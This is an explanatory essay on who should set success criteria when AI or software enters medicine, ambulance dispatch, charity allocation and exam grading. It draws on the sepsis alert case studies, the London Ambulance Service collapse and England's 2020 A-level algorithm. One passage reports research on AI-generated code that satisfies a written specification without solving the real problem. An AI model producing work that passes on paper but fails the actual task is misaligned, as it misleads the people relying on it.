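# Who should write the success criteria when AI enters a professional domain

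## What success criteria are and who could write them

A success criterion is a stated condition for judging whether a deployed system's work is good enough. When an AI system enters a professional field such as medicine or teaching, somebody has to write these criteria. The writer could be a domain professional, meaning someone trained and accountable in that field, such as a nurse, doctor or teacher. Engineers could also write them, as could affected people, meaning the patients, pupils or benefit claimants who bear the results of the system's output without operating it. In practice, a manager, purchaser or official body often writes them.

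Suppose a hospital buys software to warn its staff about sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that sepsis affects about 1.7 million Americans a year and kills up to 270,000 of them, and that mortality rises by roughly 8% with each hour of delay in treatment. The software reads the electronic health record, computes a risk score for every patient and alerts a nurse when a score passes a set threshold. Everyone at the hospital agrees that the software should "catch sepsis early", but that phrase leaves five decisions open.

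### Five decisions in one purchase

Somebody has to decide what a sepsis alert is for. Hospitals use these alerts to get a clinician to the patient quickly and to get staff to follow standard steps, such as taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics and fluids. A hospital that wants fewer deaths and one that wants a better record of completed steps could run the same software and disagree about whether it works.

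The target variable is the recorded quantity that engineers train the model to predict. The model learns from old patient records, so somebody must choose which entry in those records stands for "this patient had sepsis". A doctor's written diagnosis, a billing code and an order for antibiotics would each identify a somewhat different set of patients.

The balance between missed cases and false alarms is a separate matter. A lower threshold catches more patients who have sepsis but also sends nurses to more patients who don't. Sepsis alerts tend to favor catching cases, even though this causes many false alarms, and somebody chose that balance, knowingly or not.

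An alert can also be correct but useless, so the hospital needs a standard for good output. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that alerts in a children's intensive care unit often arrived after the bedside clinicians had already identified severe sepsis. Those late alerts meet the criterion "the patient had sepsis" but not the criterion "the staff learned something".

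Finally, somebody must decide when to change the system or switch it off. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later reported that between three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, the number of inpatients fell by 35%, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Another hospital might prefer to base the decision on a measure, such as the share of alerts that turn out to be correct, and somebody would have to choose that measure.

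### How a system can meet its specification and fail

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with deciding what to build, has a compact way of describing what can go wrong here. Two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, set it out in 1997 in a paper called "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". It rests on three kinds of statement:

- A requirement is a condition in the world that the system should help bring about.
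- A specification is what the system itself must do, in terms an engineer can build and test.
- A domain assumption is a claim about how the world behaves, whatever the system does.

Write these as R, S and D. The specification and the domain assumptions together must imply the requirement:

S, D ⊢ R

The symbol means that R follows logically from S and D, without any other facts about the world. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. The software can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. So software that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will bring the car to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brakes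 wear and the car drifts 14 inches instead, the software still meets its specification, but the car stops 5.75 inches above the floor.

The hospital's alert has the same structure:

- S: when the risk score passes the threshold, the alert appears on a nurse's screen.
- D: a nurse who receives the alert is free to act on it, and does.
- R: patients with sepsis get antibiotics earlier than they otherwise would.

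Engineers can test S without leaving the office. But R follows only if D is true, and D is false on a badly staffed night. On such a night, the alert can fire on time for the right patient without getting that patient antibiotics sooner. If it draws a nurse away from a sicker patient, that patient may get them later.

D also includes three assumptions that are easy to miss: the score rises before the staff suspect anything, the nurse can find someone who can prescribe, and antibiotics can treat the illness. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection, and those routines may not suit patients with COVID-19. They did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their counts whether the extra alerts in 2020 were wrong. That may not have mattered much to the nurses, because even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward with no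 staff to spare.

A design can rest for years on a false assumption about its domain that nobody wrote down. In *From Worlds to Machines*, the requirements engineer van Lamsweerde describes an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw on a rainy day. The braking logic may have relied on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. When an aircraft slides on a film of water, it moves but its wheels don't turn.

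He also separates assumptions about how things are from what he calls expectations, which prescribe how people should behave and which no machine can enforce. "The nurse will act on the alert" is an expectation. To make it true, someone has to write a procedure, train the staff to follow it and, in the hospital's case, employ enough of them.

Another option is to have the system perform the doubtful step itself. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study by Nahass and colleagues of a hospital alert that automatically called the rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside when a patient is deteriorating. Deaths among inpatients were lower with the automatic call, but this is an association, and other changes at the hospital could account for some of it. The design still assumes that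 the team is free to come, though a hospital may find that easier to guarantee than a free nurse on every ward.

Machine learning makes the domain assumptions harder to list, because the system's behaviour comes from data and isn't written out line by line. The argument from S to R therefore also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for false assumptions of this kind in a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. They varied the pedestrians and the weather, and found that the car failed to brake properly in bad weather, for some children, who look small to the camera, and for some people crossing from left to right. They describe three possible repairs: change the system, restate the requirement, or narrow the conditions in which the system may operate. For the sepsis alert, these might mean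 raising the threshold, promising only that a clinician will look at the patient within the hour, or keeping the alert off the COVID-19 wards. An engineer could carry out the first repair, but the other two change what the hospital is promising and to whom.

The nurses would probably have known that the middle step was false. Jackson treats the specification as a border between people who know the environment and programmers, who can check their work against the specification without knowing anything about wards or infections. That division of labour is efficient, but it also means that a programmer can do the job properly and never learn the fact that makes it fail. In the children's unit, routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the sepsis alerts. Bedside staff are well placed to notice a pattern like that, though measuring it took a systematic review of the alerts.

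### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A specification can refer only to things the system can register, and the system can't register that a patient lived because of an alert. People therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. A hospital might measure how fast nurses respond to alerts. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If managers judge wards by response time, nurses have a reason to dismiss alerts before they have seen the patient, which improves the response time without helping patients.

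Software can go wrong in a similar way even when nobody is gaming the criteria. In *The Specification Paradox*, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) use "specification overfitting" to describe AI-generated programs that closely satisfy the written specification but don't solve the problem it was meant to address. They expect this to matter more as AI writes more of the code. An experienced programmer may ask about a strange or contradictory requirement, whereas an AI system may build something plausible from it. If they are right, whoever writes the criteria will no longer have a programmer to catch some of the mistakes.

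### Who has a claim to write them

A group can claim the task of writing success criteria on three grounds. Its members may know the facts or methods on which a criterion depends, they may have a stake because they will live with the result, or they may be accountable for the outcome and could lose a licence, a lawsuit or a job over it. A group often has one of these without the others. For example, the engineer who sets the threshold for a sepsis alert may know a great deal about it but never have to explain a death to a family. The patient has the most at stake and may know nothing about alert thresholds.

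Expertise is also limited to particular subjects. Kahn and Kohli, in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, give the example of building an airliner, where passengers should have a say about comfort but not about wing strength, and structural engineers should not define comfort. A group might therefore have a good claim to make one of the five decisions but a poor claim to make another.

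Domain professionals have the most obvious claim to write the criteria. They know which assumptions about their field are false, and they are responsible for their patients or pupils. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of research, reports that checking whether requirements are complete and feasible depends heavily on knowledge of the field. In an opinion piece, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) argues that developers of diagnostic AI routinely leave out clinicians, who can tell a real sign of disease from a by-product of how hospitals treat patients. The argument against professionals is that they have interests of their own. Many trainee doctors, for example, find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. The alerts may be bad for patients or just a nuisance to the doctors, and a criterion written by those doctors could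 easily confuse the two.

The engineers' argument starts from how easily a sensible-sounding criterion goes wrong. If 2 patients in 100 have sepsis, a system that never raises an alert is right about 98 of them, so a hospital that asks for "95% accuracy" could get a system that detects no cases. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) concludes from interviews with four data scientists that nobody can state good requirements for such systems without understanding how to measure their performance. The sample is small and represents only the engineers' side, but the sepsis arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

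Engineers can also see consequences that ward staff cannot. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a while to spare the staff, which is what a tired nurse would ask for. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled this practice and found that the alerts did barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later ones that mattered. The Warsaw example, however, counts against the engineers. They can verify that a system meets its specification, but that part of the argument is the least likely to reveal a false assumption about the world. They also tend to answer directly to an employer or a client, and only indirectly to a patient.

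The people a system affects have a stake in how it performs, and they sometimes know things that no one else does. Togo's government used machine learning on mobile phone records to decide who qualified for cash payments during the pandemic. Privacy specialists worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could re-identify people in the data. When Kahn interviewed people in rural villages, they raised different harms, those that follow when a spouse, a household or the neighbours learn what is in the records. Specialists writing the criteria alone would probably have left those harms out.

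The objection comes from the same fieldwork. Kahn and her colleagues began by asking villagers which uses of phone data the government should allow, and often got blank stares. The villagers had plenty to say once the researchers explained the data with pictures and stories and asked them how they would feel if particular people saw it. So the problem may lie more with the question than with the people. The objection still has some force for a decision like the alert threshold, which is hard to relate to anyone's daily life, and a patient in the middle of a septic crisis can't be asked at all.

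Managers, purchasers and official bodies usually write the success criteria already. *The Phases of Requirements Engineering*, an open textbook from Rebus Community, warns that on some projects one person holds all the decision-making power, and that it is often the person who is paying. This is defensible, because someone has to choose when nurses and engineers disagree, and only a manager who controls the staffing budget can make "a nurse is free to act" true. But these people work far from the bedside, and a criterion that suits a contract or a guideline may have little to do with whether the system works on a given ward. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes international treatment guidelines, strongly recommends that hospitals screen inpatients for sepsis. Automated prediction tools then spread across US hospitals, which commonly installed them without checking them on their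 own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The study tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital stays and advised every hospital using the model to check it on its own patients, because most alerts were false and accuracy varied widely between institutions.

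## Deciding whom to involve

Whoever pays for an AI system usually decides who else gets a say in its success criteria. A hospital manager could write the criteria alone, ask a few nurses for advice, or put nurses and patients on the project team and give them a vote. The manager will want to know whether the extra time spent involving others leads to a better system. Researchers have studied this question for ordinary software since around 1960, and their work is the largest body of evidence on it.

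### What the reviews found

Bano and Zowghi (2014), in *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*, reviewed 87 empirical studies from 1980 to 2012. They counted 59 that found user involvement helped a system succeed, 7 that found it hurt and 21 that were inconclusive. The paper's abstract gives totals of 52, 12 and 23, though the abstract of an earlier conference version, *User involvement in software development and system success* (2013), has the first set. On either count, most of the studies were positive, compared with only 36% in an earlier review covering 1959 to 1981 and 37% in another covering 1982 to 1992, both cited by Bano and Zowghi.

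In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, He and King (2008) combined the findings of 82 studies and called user participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". Participation improved attitudes and behaviour, such as whether people liked the system and used it, more than productivity, which includes team performance and project quality. Harris and Weistroffer, in *Does User Participation Lead to System Success*, concluded that participation is critical, but they drew on only 14 studies.

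Abelein and Paech (2013), in *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, gathered correlations from 86 studies. Fifty studies related how a team ran its project, including how much users took part, to some measure of success. The relationship was positive in 47 of them, but the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.69, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.69 means that differences in how teams worked go along with almost half of the variation in success (0.69 squared is about 0.48). At −0.47, more participation or communication went with less success. For instance, a 1996 study by Heinbokel and colleagues found that projects with more user participation did worse on measures related to time and budget, presumably because working with users takes time and money.

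The two largest reviews aren't independent, since 41 studies appear in both. When they agree, they are partly counting the same evidence twice.

Only two of the 87 studies that Bano and Zowghi reviewed discussed how to choose which users to involve. One of the two reported that deeper involvement did not increase satisfaction among lower-level staff or people who use systems for routine transactions. Bano and Zowghi also found no convincing evidence that involving users at the start, when the team is settling the requirements, matters more than involving them at other stages, though many writers recommend it.

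### Why the evidence is weak on cause

Suppose a survey finds that nurses who say they took part in choosing a new records system rate it higher than those who did not. Participation may have improved the system, but a well-run hospital with a generous budget may also both consult its nurses and buy good software, and a simple system is easier both to discuss with nurses and to get right. Abelein and Paech point out that correlations have no direction. The arrows in their diagrams run from participation to success because the original researchers hypothesized that direction.

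Surveys made up 46 of the 87 studies in Bano and Zowghi's review, and they have a further weakness when the same person reports both how much consultation took place and how good the software is. A nurse in a good mood will tend to remember more consultation and give the software a better score. If mood accounts for a fifth of the variation in each answer, the two answers will have a correlation of 0.2 even when participation has no bearing on quality. About two-thirds of the surveys had positive results, compared with 40% of the case studies, in which researchers follow a project more closely. That fits the suspicion that surveys overstate the benefits of participation, although researchers may also prefer to write case studies about projects in trouble.

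Most researchers measured success by asking users whether they were satisfied, because the costs and benefits of a system are hard to put into money. Satisfaction is some evidence that a system is good, but people tend to like what they helped to make, so satisfaction would rise even if participation did nothing except make them feel heard. For a sepsis alert, the measure would also miss the main point, the effect on patients, because patients don't fill in the questionnaire.

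### Acceptance or knowledge

He and King advise a project team to decide whether it is trying to improve users' attitudes or their productivity. If the team worries that staff will refuse to use the system, it should get future users to feel that the system matters to them. If it worries that the system won't do the job, it needs people who can give developers the knowledge of the field that they lack. These may be different people. A hospital that wants its staff to accept a sepsis alert should probably hear from every ward. If it is worried about false assumptions, it might do better to spend several hours with two or three night nurses who know when nobody will be free to respond to an alert.

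Acceptance matters to patients because a sepsis alert helps them only if nurses trust it enough to act. Participation can help win that trust, but nurses who helped choose a poor alert may also follow it more faithfully than they should.

Patients hardly appear in this research because a "user" is typically someone who operates the system. Bano and Zowghi cite one scheme whose "tertiary users" include both the people a system affects and the people who influence its purchase, so a hospital's patients would be in the same category as its finance director.

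### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

The collapse of London's ambulance dispatch system in October 1992 is easier to learn from than a correlation because investigators traced who wrote the requirements and what those people got wrong. The software wasn't AI in the modern sense, but it automated the professional judgement of which ambulance to send. The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The authority, which managed the service, appointed an ambulance chief executive, a computer auditor and a former chief conciliator in labour disputes to investigate.

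London's control room had worked on paper. An assistant wrote down the details of a call, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. An allocator then chose an ambulance, using radio reports and notes about each vehicle, and a colleague phoned the ambulance station or radioed the crew. National standards allowed three minutes for all this and 14 minutes for the ambulance to arrive, and the service fell far short of them.

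Managers wanted a computer to make most of the decisions about which ambulance to send. It would track every vehicle by radio, and crews would report their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the cab. The computer would propose the best ambulance, and the person who had taken the call could send it if it was within 11 minutes of the incident. Only the harder cases would go to a human allocator. No other emergency service in Britain had tried to automate dispatch to this extent.

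A contract analyst wrote most of the requirements, with direct help from the service's systems manager, who had spent his career in the ambulance service and wasn't a computing professional. The Director of Support Services chaired the team, which also included the control room manager. The team therefore had people who knew ambulance work, but it lacked the crews who would have to press the buttons. Managers invited union representatives, but relations were bad after a damaging pay dispute, and the unions were at first reluctant to let their members take part. The inquiry team found no evidence that anybody formally signed off the finished document.

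The design relied on the computer always having accurate information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. But radio signals failed in some parts of London, and the channels jammed at shift changes. A crew dealing with a bad emergency might forget to press a button, or might take a different vehicle from the one the computer had assigned. Anyone who had worked on an ambulance would have known most of this.

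Managers also knew that stations were used to deciding for themselves which crew to send, and they expected the computer to end this practice. In van Lamsweerde's terms, they had mistaken an expectation for a fact. The inquiry team called their belief "misguided or naive". Crews and stations could carry on as before, and each time they did, the computer's information about the fleet became less accurate.

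The allocators knew how to correct the computer's mistakes. During partial trials in 1992, they kept paper records, worked alongside the radio operators and overrode bad proposals.

The managers also had success criteria for the purchase, eight factors ranked by importance. The ability to do the job came first, ease of use by staff third, the timetable sixth and cost seventh. In practice, only bids that met the deadline of 8 January 1992 made the shortlist, and the financial rules favoured the lowest tender. The winning bid of £937,463 was about £700,000 below the next. Consultants had advised allowing 19 months even for an off-the-shelf package, but the service allowed about 11 for a system that nobody had built before. Some of the losing bidders warned that the radio network might not cope, and the inquiry team found no sign that anyone acted on the warning.

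After missing that deadline, the service switched over fully at 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992. The log of known problems still had 81 open entries, two of them in a category the service defined as severe. On the same day, the service removed the paper records, rearranged the control room, separated the allocators from the radio operators and told staff to keep voice contact to a minimum. These changes removed most of the ways people had been correcting the computer.

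As calls built up, the computer lost track of more vehicles. It sent several ambulances to one incident, or picked a distant one when a closer one was free. Error messages came in faster than staff could clear them, older ones scrolled off the screen, and the growing queue slowed the computer down. People who had waited too long rang again, and average ringing times peaked at around ten minutes. Some calls disappeared and some ambulances took several hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*. Yet the service carried fewer patients on each of those two days than on an average day that month. On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to a partly manual method.

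*Safety failure*, a later account, repeats a belief that about 20 people died. The inquiry team said no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a patient's death.

The team also concluded that the computer had not technically failed on those two days, because it mostly did what its designers intended. The problem was similar to that of the lift with worn brakes, but on a much larger scale.

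The crews could have exposed the assumption about perfect information, but involving them probably would not have prevented the failure. Don Page, who led the inquiry, faulted managers for not listening to staff observations, according to Learning on Screen's catalogue note on a radio interview, *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993). But his team thought that even the best labour relations were unlikely to have saved such an incomplete and unstable system, and that no software company could have delivered a working one in the time. The crews also would not have prevented a separate crash on 4 November, when the computer ran out of memory because of a stray piece of code a programmer had left in it three weeks earlier.

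The crews also had their own interests. Because the computer sent the nearest free ambulance regardless of its home station, they often ended a shift far from base, in districts they didn't know. Patients have reason to care whether a driver knows the streets, but much less reason to care about the driver's journey back. A crew member could easily raise both complaints in the same meeting, and somebody would have to separate them.

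### A right to decide

The inquiry team wanted staff to have "ownership" of any future system, mainly so that it would work. The Scandinavian tradition of participatory design goes further, holding that workers should share in decisions about their tools whether or not this improves the tools. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues) traces the tradition to efforts in the 1960s to involve workers in planning their jobs and workplaces.

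Trade unions did much to shape participatory design, the practice of involving workers in designing the systems they will use. In the early 1970s the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union to help its members form their own views about computers in their factories. Later agreements gave workers a right to information and a say when employers brought in new systems. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, Swedish and Danish researchers worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on tools for laying out newspaper pages. Typographers acted out future ways of working on cardboard and plywood mock-ups before anyone had built the software. London's ambulance service, however, consulted crews about the terminals in their cabs only after the project was under way, and then had to change the design.

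Deciding who counts as a "user" is partly a political choice. Bano and Zowghi note that participatory design counts the operational workers affected by a system as users but leaves out their managers, whereas an American method called Joint Application Development includes managers. Abelein and Paech explain that in user-centred design, designers study what people need but don't necessarily let them take part in the final decisions. A hospital could follow any of these methods, or one of the clinical versions called co-design, and truthfully say it had involved its nurses.

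A right to decide doesn't depend on the mixed results of the reviews. Citizens keep the vote even when elections produce bad policies, and on this view nurses would be entitled to a say over equipment that governs their shifts even if their input didn't improve it.

How far the right extends is less clear. An ambulance crew has a good claim to help decide how the terminal in the cab works, but a much weaker claim to decide how long a patient with chest pain should wait. If living with a decision gives people a right to share in making it, patients have that right too, and a union of ambulance workers or nurses can't exercise it for them.

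### An algorithm built by vote

Lee and colleagues tried to define such a right precisely. For work published in 2019, they spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers decided which shelter, food pantry or similar organisation would get each donation, and volunteers drove it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled over 100 donations. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saved driving but tended to favour richer areas, where many of the donors were. Engineers can measure the extra driving needed to reach poorer neighbourhoods, but their training doesn't prepare them to decide how much of it is justified.

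The researchers recruited 23 participants from among the charity's staff, the recipient organisations, the volunteers and the donors, and 15 of them completed every individual session. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of made-up recipients and said which should get the donation. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since their last donation. From these choices the researchers fitted a scoring model for each participant:

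μᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x

Here x lists the factors for a possible recipient, βᵢ lists the weights that participant i seems to give them, and the result is that participant's score for the recipient.

Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand and then choose whether that rule or the fitted model better reflected their views. Ten chose the fitted model and five their own rule. One man preferred his rule, which matched 76% of his choices, to a fitted model that matched 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than from case-by-case answers.

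The models then voted on each donation using the Borda rule. Each model ranked all m possible recipients and gave m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second and so on down to zero. Suppose one model ranks three pantries A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. Then A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1, so B wins.

All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to the recipient organisations, 19% to the volunteers and 11% to the donors. Three staff members took part, so each held about 15% of the voting power, more than all the donors together.

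When the researchers ran the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants trusted it and considered it fair, and the exercise revealed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding. The study involved a small group of volunteers and tested the algorithm only on old records, so it shows that people without technical training can set the criteria for an algorithm, but not how well the result would work in daily use.

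The people who would eat the food had no vote. The researchers reasoned that these people knew little about how the food reached them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. Kahn's interviews in Togo suggest that pictures and stories might have addressed the lack of knowledge, but the charity would still have lacked contact details.

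### Participation without power

Even the people with votes controlled only part of the system. The researchers picked the eight factors, based on what participants in an earlier study had mentioned most and on what data they could get. A dispatcher made the final choice from a list of twelve. Critics of participation worry about much weaker arrangements, in which an organisation consults people and then does what it had already planned.

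Bano and Zowghi reproduce a 1984 scale by Ives and Olson of how much users are involved in developing software. It runs from no involvement to strong control, where users may pay for the system out of their own budgets. Near the bottom is "symbolic involvement", in which developers ask for users' input and ignore it. Higher up, users give advice, sign off each stage or join the design team.

In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues criticize AI developers and warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses participation to make a system look better even though the participants had no real chance to change it. Delgado and colleagues examined participatory AI projects in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) and found that consultation was much more common than shared control.

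Symbolic involvement can be worse than none. The problems Bano and Zowghi list include users who turn against a system after developers ignore their feedback, and developers who try to manipulate users into accepting a system that doesn't meet their needs.

Advice is often worth having even when the adviser has no power. A crew can correctly report a radio black spot without having a vote, and a manager who wants the system to work has every reason to listen. But the London managers also wanted to meet a deadline. They disregarded advice from consultants and warnings from bidders, neither of whom had any part in the quarrel with the unions. It's hard to believe they would have paid more attention to advice from crews, but a right to withhold sign-off would have been harder to ignore.

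There are also decent reasons to limit participants' power. Managers have to answer for the service, and staff could use a veto to protect their own routines. Some people also don't want to take part. Users' lack of motivation was the obstacle that came up most often in Bano and Zowghi's review, and a union may reasonably suspect that helping to write the requirements means sharing the blame for them.

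How much power people need seems to depend on what a criterion rests on. If it rests on a fact, such as whether crews can always report their status, their advice may be enough, provided that somebody has to answer it in writing before the project goes ahead. If it divides benefits and burdens, as the choice between driving time and need does, knowledge of the field won't settle it, and the people who carry the burden have a claim to a vote. The size of the vote also matters, since one patient on a committee of twelve will rarely change a decision. The food donors, with 11 votes in 100, weren't much stronger, but they had helped to set that figure and had given themselves one of the smallest shares.

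## Stating what the system is for

Nurses who have a vote on a project team may still have no say in the biggest decision, which is what the system is for, because someone, usually a manager, a purchaser or a minister, made it before the team first met. In 2020 the British education secretary made such a decision in one sentence of a letter, and the consequences are unusually well documented.

### England's A-level grades

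Pupils in England who want to go to university usually take A levels at 18, and universities make offers that depend on their grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. In his *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (2020), the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, asked Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to replace them with grades based on schools' own judgements and other evidence. He also asked Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

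He had good reasons. Ofqual already had a legal duty to maintain standards, and the pupils of 2020 would compete for places and jobs with those of 2019 and 2021. Teachers also tend to overestimate grades. In past research, about a third of their estimates were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low.

Ofqual (2020), in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, set out five aims, the first being to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. When it consulted the public, 89% of respondents supported the aims, but the minister had already issued his instruction. Ofqual saw that the aims and the instruction could conflict. It had reason to be lenient, because wrongly marking a pupil down would do far more harm than wrongly marking one up. But the minister's letter weighed against leniency, and Ofqual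 mostly followed it, allowing some leniency in the details.

Teachers gave an A or A* to 37.7% of entries, whereas 25.2% of entries received those grades in 2019. With about 718,000 entries, any method that kept to the 2019 share would have had to lower roughly 90,000 of the teachers' A and A* grades to a B or below. The minister's instruction had largely fixed how many pupils would lose out, though Ofqual's statisticians could affect which ones.

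Ofqual asked each school for the grade it expected each pupil to get and for a ranking of its pupils in each subject. Teachers are good at ranking: in earlier studies their estimates had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.85 with actual results. So except in small classes, Ofqual used the ranking and set the teachers' grades aside. For each school and subject, it predicted the share of pupils who would reach a given grade or better:

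P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade in recent years. The term q is the share expected to reach it this year, based on the pupils' earlier exam results and the national pattern, and p is the same figure for the school's past pupils. The difference q − p therefore measures how much stronger this year's group looks. The last term, r, is the proportion of pupils with earlier results on file, and it shrinks the adjustment when many records are missing.

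Ofqual gives the example of a school with 35 pupils in a subject, where 42.7% of past pupils got a B or better. This year's group looked stronger, so the prediction rose to 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or about 47.5%. The top 17 pupils in the ranking therefore got at least a B. The predicted failure rate was 3.1%, or one pupil, so the pupil ranked last got a U, even if her teacher had expected a C. A final step moved some borderline pupils up or down to match the intended national totals.

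A pupil's work could therefore affect her grade mainly through her place in the ranking. If nobody at her school had got an A* in physics for years, she was unlikely to get one, however good she was. Before the results came out, one message in Schools Week's *John Dickens – email search results* (2021) warned that schools' past results would determine grades and that this would hold back pupils at improving schools. Ofqual had considered an allowance for these schools. But it found that only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national trend in both 2015 and 2016 in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, so it couldn't predict which schools would keep improving. This reasoning was statistically sound, but it didn't help pupils at schools that really had improved.

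Small classes needed different treatment because the results of a few past pupils are a poor guide to how the next few will do. Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades when the harmonic mean of the class size and the school's past entries was below 15, and it used those grades alone for the smallest classes. The harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number, so a class of 8 with 24 past pupils counts as 12.

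Since teachers' grades were generous, pupils in small classes tended to do better. Latin classes were in the smallest size category at 72% of the schools that entered pupils, and the share of A*s in Latin was 19 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In biology, only 8% of schools had classes in that category, and the share of A*s was 0.2 points above the prediction. Fee-paying schools tend to have smaller classes, so their pupils probably gained more. Ofqual could have offset this by marking everybody else down, but decided this would be unfair to pupils in large classes.

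Pupils received their results on 13 August. The share of A and A* grades was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019, so the model had done roughly what the minister asked. About 39% of grades were below the teachers' assessments, most of them by one grade. In its *Executive summary*, Ofqual emphasized that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. It had tested the model by a similar standard, and in 51 of 55 subjects more than 90% of the predictions were within one grade. That is a reasonable way for a statistician to check a model, but it counted a B as a success even when the pupil needed an A for her university place.

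She also had little hope on appeal. Williamson had written that appeals should focus on whether the process used the right data and was correctly applied, which left little room to argue that she was much better than her school's past pupils. She could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most courses starting that year.

On 17 August, after pupils protested, the government stopped holding them to the calculated grades. According to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each pupil received the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. As a result, at least 37.7% of entries got an A or A*, and the grades no longer served their original purpose. The new rule was unfair in a different way, because it helped pupils with strict teachers less than pupils with generous ones.

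On results day, Williamson had sent Ofqual another instruction, the *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August* (2020), in which he wrote that his overriding priority had been for pupils to receive grades "that reflected the work they had put in". This purpose differs from keeping the distribution of grades steady, and he had not told Ofqual which to put first.

### Predicted recovery times in American insurance

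Medicare Advantage plans let older Americans receive their government-funded health benefits through a private insurer. UnitedHealthcare is the largest seller of these plans. Patients who leave hospital may need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation, and nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how much care they will need.

UnitedHealth says the tool's purpose is to give information. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth. The spokesperson said the tool helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. The spokesperson also said the company does not use it to decide coverage and bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

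In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set naviHealth staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. A target for the average across many patients would give staff more flexibility, but they would still have to offset each slow recovery with a shorter stay for someone else.

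If STAT's report is right, Optum's statement could still be literally true. Staff would make the decisions, but they would have a strong reason to follow the tool's predictions. Such a target would also make the tool look more accurate than it is. If a patient leaves on day 20 because her insurer stopped paying, and the insurer stopped because the tool predicted 20 days, the prediction looks correct even if she wasn't ready to go home.

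No court has ruled on whether any of this happened. The families of two deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and wrongly deny care. Two claims survived the company's attempt to have the case dismissed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. Both concern what the insurer promised its customers. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that they paid for a promised claims review process and that the company substituted nH Predict for it.

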